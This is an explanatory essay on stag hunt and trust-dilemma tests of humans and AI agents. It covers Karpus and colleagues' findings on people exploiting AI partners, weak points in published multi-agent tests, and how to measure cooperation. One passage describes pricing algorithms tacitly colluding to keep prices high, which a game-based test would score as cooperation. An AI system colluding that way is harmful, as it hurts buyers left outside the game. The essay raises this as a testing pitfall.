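*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared how people treat human and AI partners. Each participant played one game once, and the AI copied the choices of earlier human players. In the stag hunt, players got 100 points each if both hunted stag. A player who hunted stag alone got nothing, and a player who hunted hare always got 50. Hunting stag therefore had the higher expected score only if the partner was more than 1/2 likely to hunt stag too. Participants also predicted what their partner would do.

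| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from humans in every game. In the stag hunt, 78% predicted that a human would cooperate and 79% that an AI would. Karpus and colleagues concluded that people trust machines but are more willing to exploit them, which would explain why the large drops in cooperation came in games where a player gains by exploiting a partner.

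The stag hunt is the weakest part of this evidence. The drop from 86% to 80% wasn't statistically significant, but with 205 participants the true difference could be anything from a 16-point drop to a 5-point rise, a range that includes the 13-point drops in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. Reliably detecting a gap between 86% and 80% would take about 600 people per group. Among people who predicted cooperation, 98% cooperated with a human and 91% with an AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute this difference to participants being less confident in their predictions about the AI.

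The predictions don't fully explain the choices either. Of the 44 people who predicted that their partner would hunt hare, 18 hunted stag anyway. If they thought their partner was more likely to hunt hare than stag, hunting stag lowered their expected score. They may have been guessing, or they may have cared about something other than their own points.

Participants who cooperated with an AI were more likely to say they did so for their own benefit, while those who cooperated with a human more often mentioned mutual benefit. Similar stag rates can therefore come from different motives, in people as well as in software. The study predates widespread use of chatbots, so people may treat AI partners differently now.

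### Weak points in published tests

Some tests are easier than their descriptions suggest. Liu and colleagues call universal hare the risk-dominant equilibrium, but the threshold in the two-player version of their game is exactly 1/2, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. The example stag hunt in the survey by Fatima and colleagues has the same threshold. Yasir and colleagues also call universal hare risk-dominant, in a grid world where the rewards put the threshold at only 0.12. A reader who accepts this label will think that agents hunting stag in these games have overcome a strong pull towards safety. In Dal Bó and colleagues' games with thresholds of 0.40 or below, at least 80% of people were hunting stag by the last round.

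Liu and colleagues also used one set of payoffs throughout, and every group consisted of copies of a single model. Copies may share habits that fail with other partners. Similarly, Gonzales and colleagues found that reinforcement learners with comparable scores in self-play can perform very differently in cross-play.

A model's choices can also match a theory of belief without the model holding the beliefs it describes. Liu and colleagues compared their agents with three rules for estimating how likely others were to report stag. One used only the current round's reports, one also carried over an estimate from earlier rounds, and one gave more weight to agents whose reports had matched the group's results. All three rules predicted the agents' choices about equally well, so the match doesn't show which rule, if any, the agents used. Liu and colleagues state that these estimates don't measure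 what the agents believed.

Small samples are easier to fix. If a model hunts stag in ten answers out of ten, its true rate could still be as low as 69%. More answers to the same prompt would narrow that range, but would not show how the model responds to other payoffs or wordings. A tester who can collect only 200 answers would often learn more from 20 at each of ten thresholds than from all 200 at one.

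### Is hunting hare a defection?

Fatima and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma gives one reason for calling hare "defection". Under that definition, each player must prefer that the other doesn't defect, whether or not they defect themselves. Hunting hare meets this condition in the hunters' table, where even a hare hunter prefers a partner who hunts stag, but not in the last of Battalio and colleagues' games, where a hare hunter gets 40 if the partner also hunts hare and 35 if the partner hunts stag.

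Even when hunting hare fits the definition of "defection", the word suggests betrayal, but hunting hare is the best response to a partner who seems unlikely to hunt stag. Suppose an agent plays the hunters' game with partners whose records it can see. Half of them always hunt stag and half always hunt hare.

| Agent's policy | "Cooperation rate" | Agent's average payoff | Partners' average payoff |
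|---|---|---|---|
| Always hunts stag | 100% | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Matches the partner | 50% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Always hunts hare | 0% | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The agent that matches its partners earns the most, and its pair has the highest combined earnings, while the agent with the perfect cooperation rate earns the least. A cooperation rate alone doesn't show this, so testers could report stag rates separately for reliable and unreliable partners, along with what each player earned.

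A high stag rate can also be bad for people outside the game. Fatima and colleagues mention tacit collusion, in which pricing algorithms keep prices high without any explicit agreement. Repetition can turn price-setting into a stag hunt, just as it can turn the prisoner's dilemma into one. Each seller then does best if both keep their prices high, but a seller that does so alone loses customers. The payoff table leaves out the buyers, so a tester would record successful collusion as cooperation.

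### What the game does well

The trust dilemma is a better test of doubt about a partner than the prisoner's dilemma, where a player may defect out of either fear or greed. A selfish player's beliefs about its partner help explain its choice in a trust dilemma but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Karpus and colleagues used this difference to distinguish mistrust of machines from willingness to exploit them.

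A trust dilemma removes greed as a reason to hunt hare, but an agent may still do so to finish ahead of a partner who hunts stag. In the hunters' table, an agent that subtracts more than a quarter of its partner's payoff from its own will hunt hare even when its partner is certain to hunt stag. A language model that treats every game as a contest might do this. Testers can check by adding a round in which the agent knows that its partner has already committed to the stag. An agent that wants only to maximise its own payoff will then hunt stag too, however much it dislikes risk, so one that still hunts hare is either competing with its partner or has misunderstood the game.
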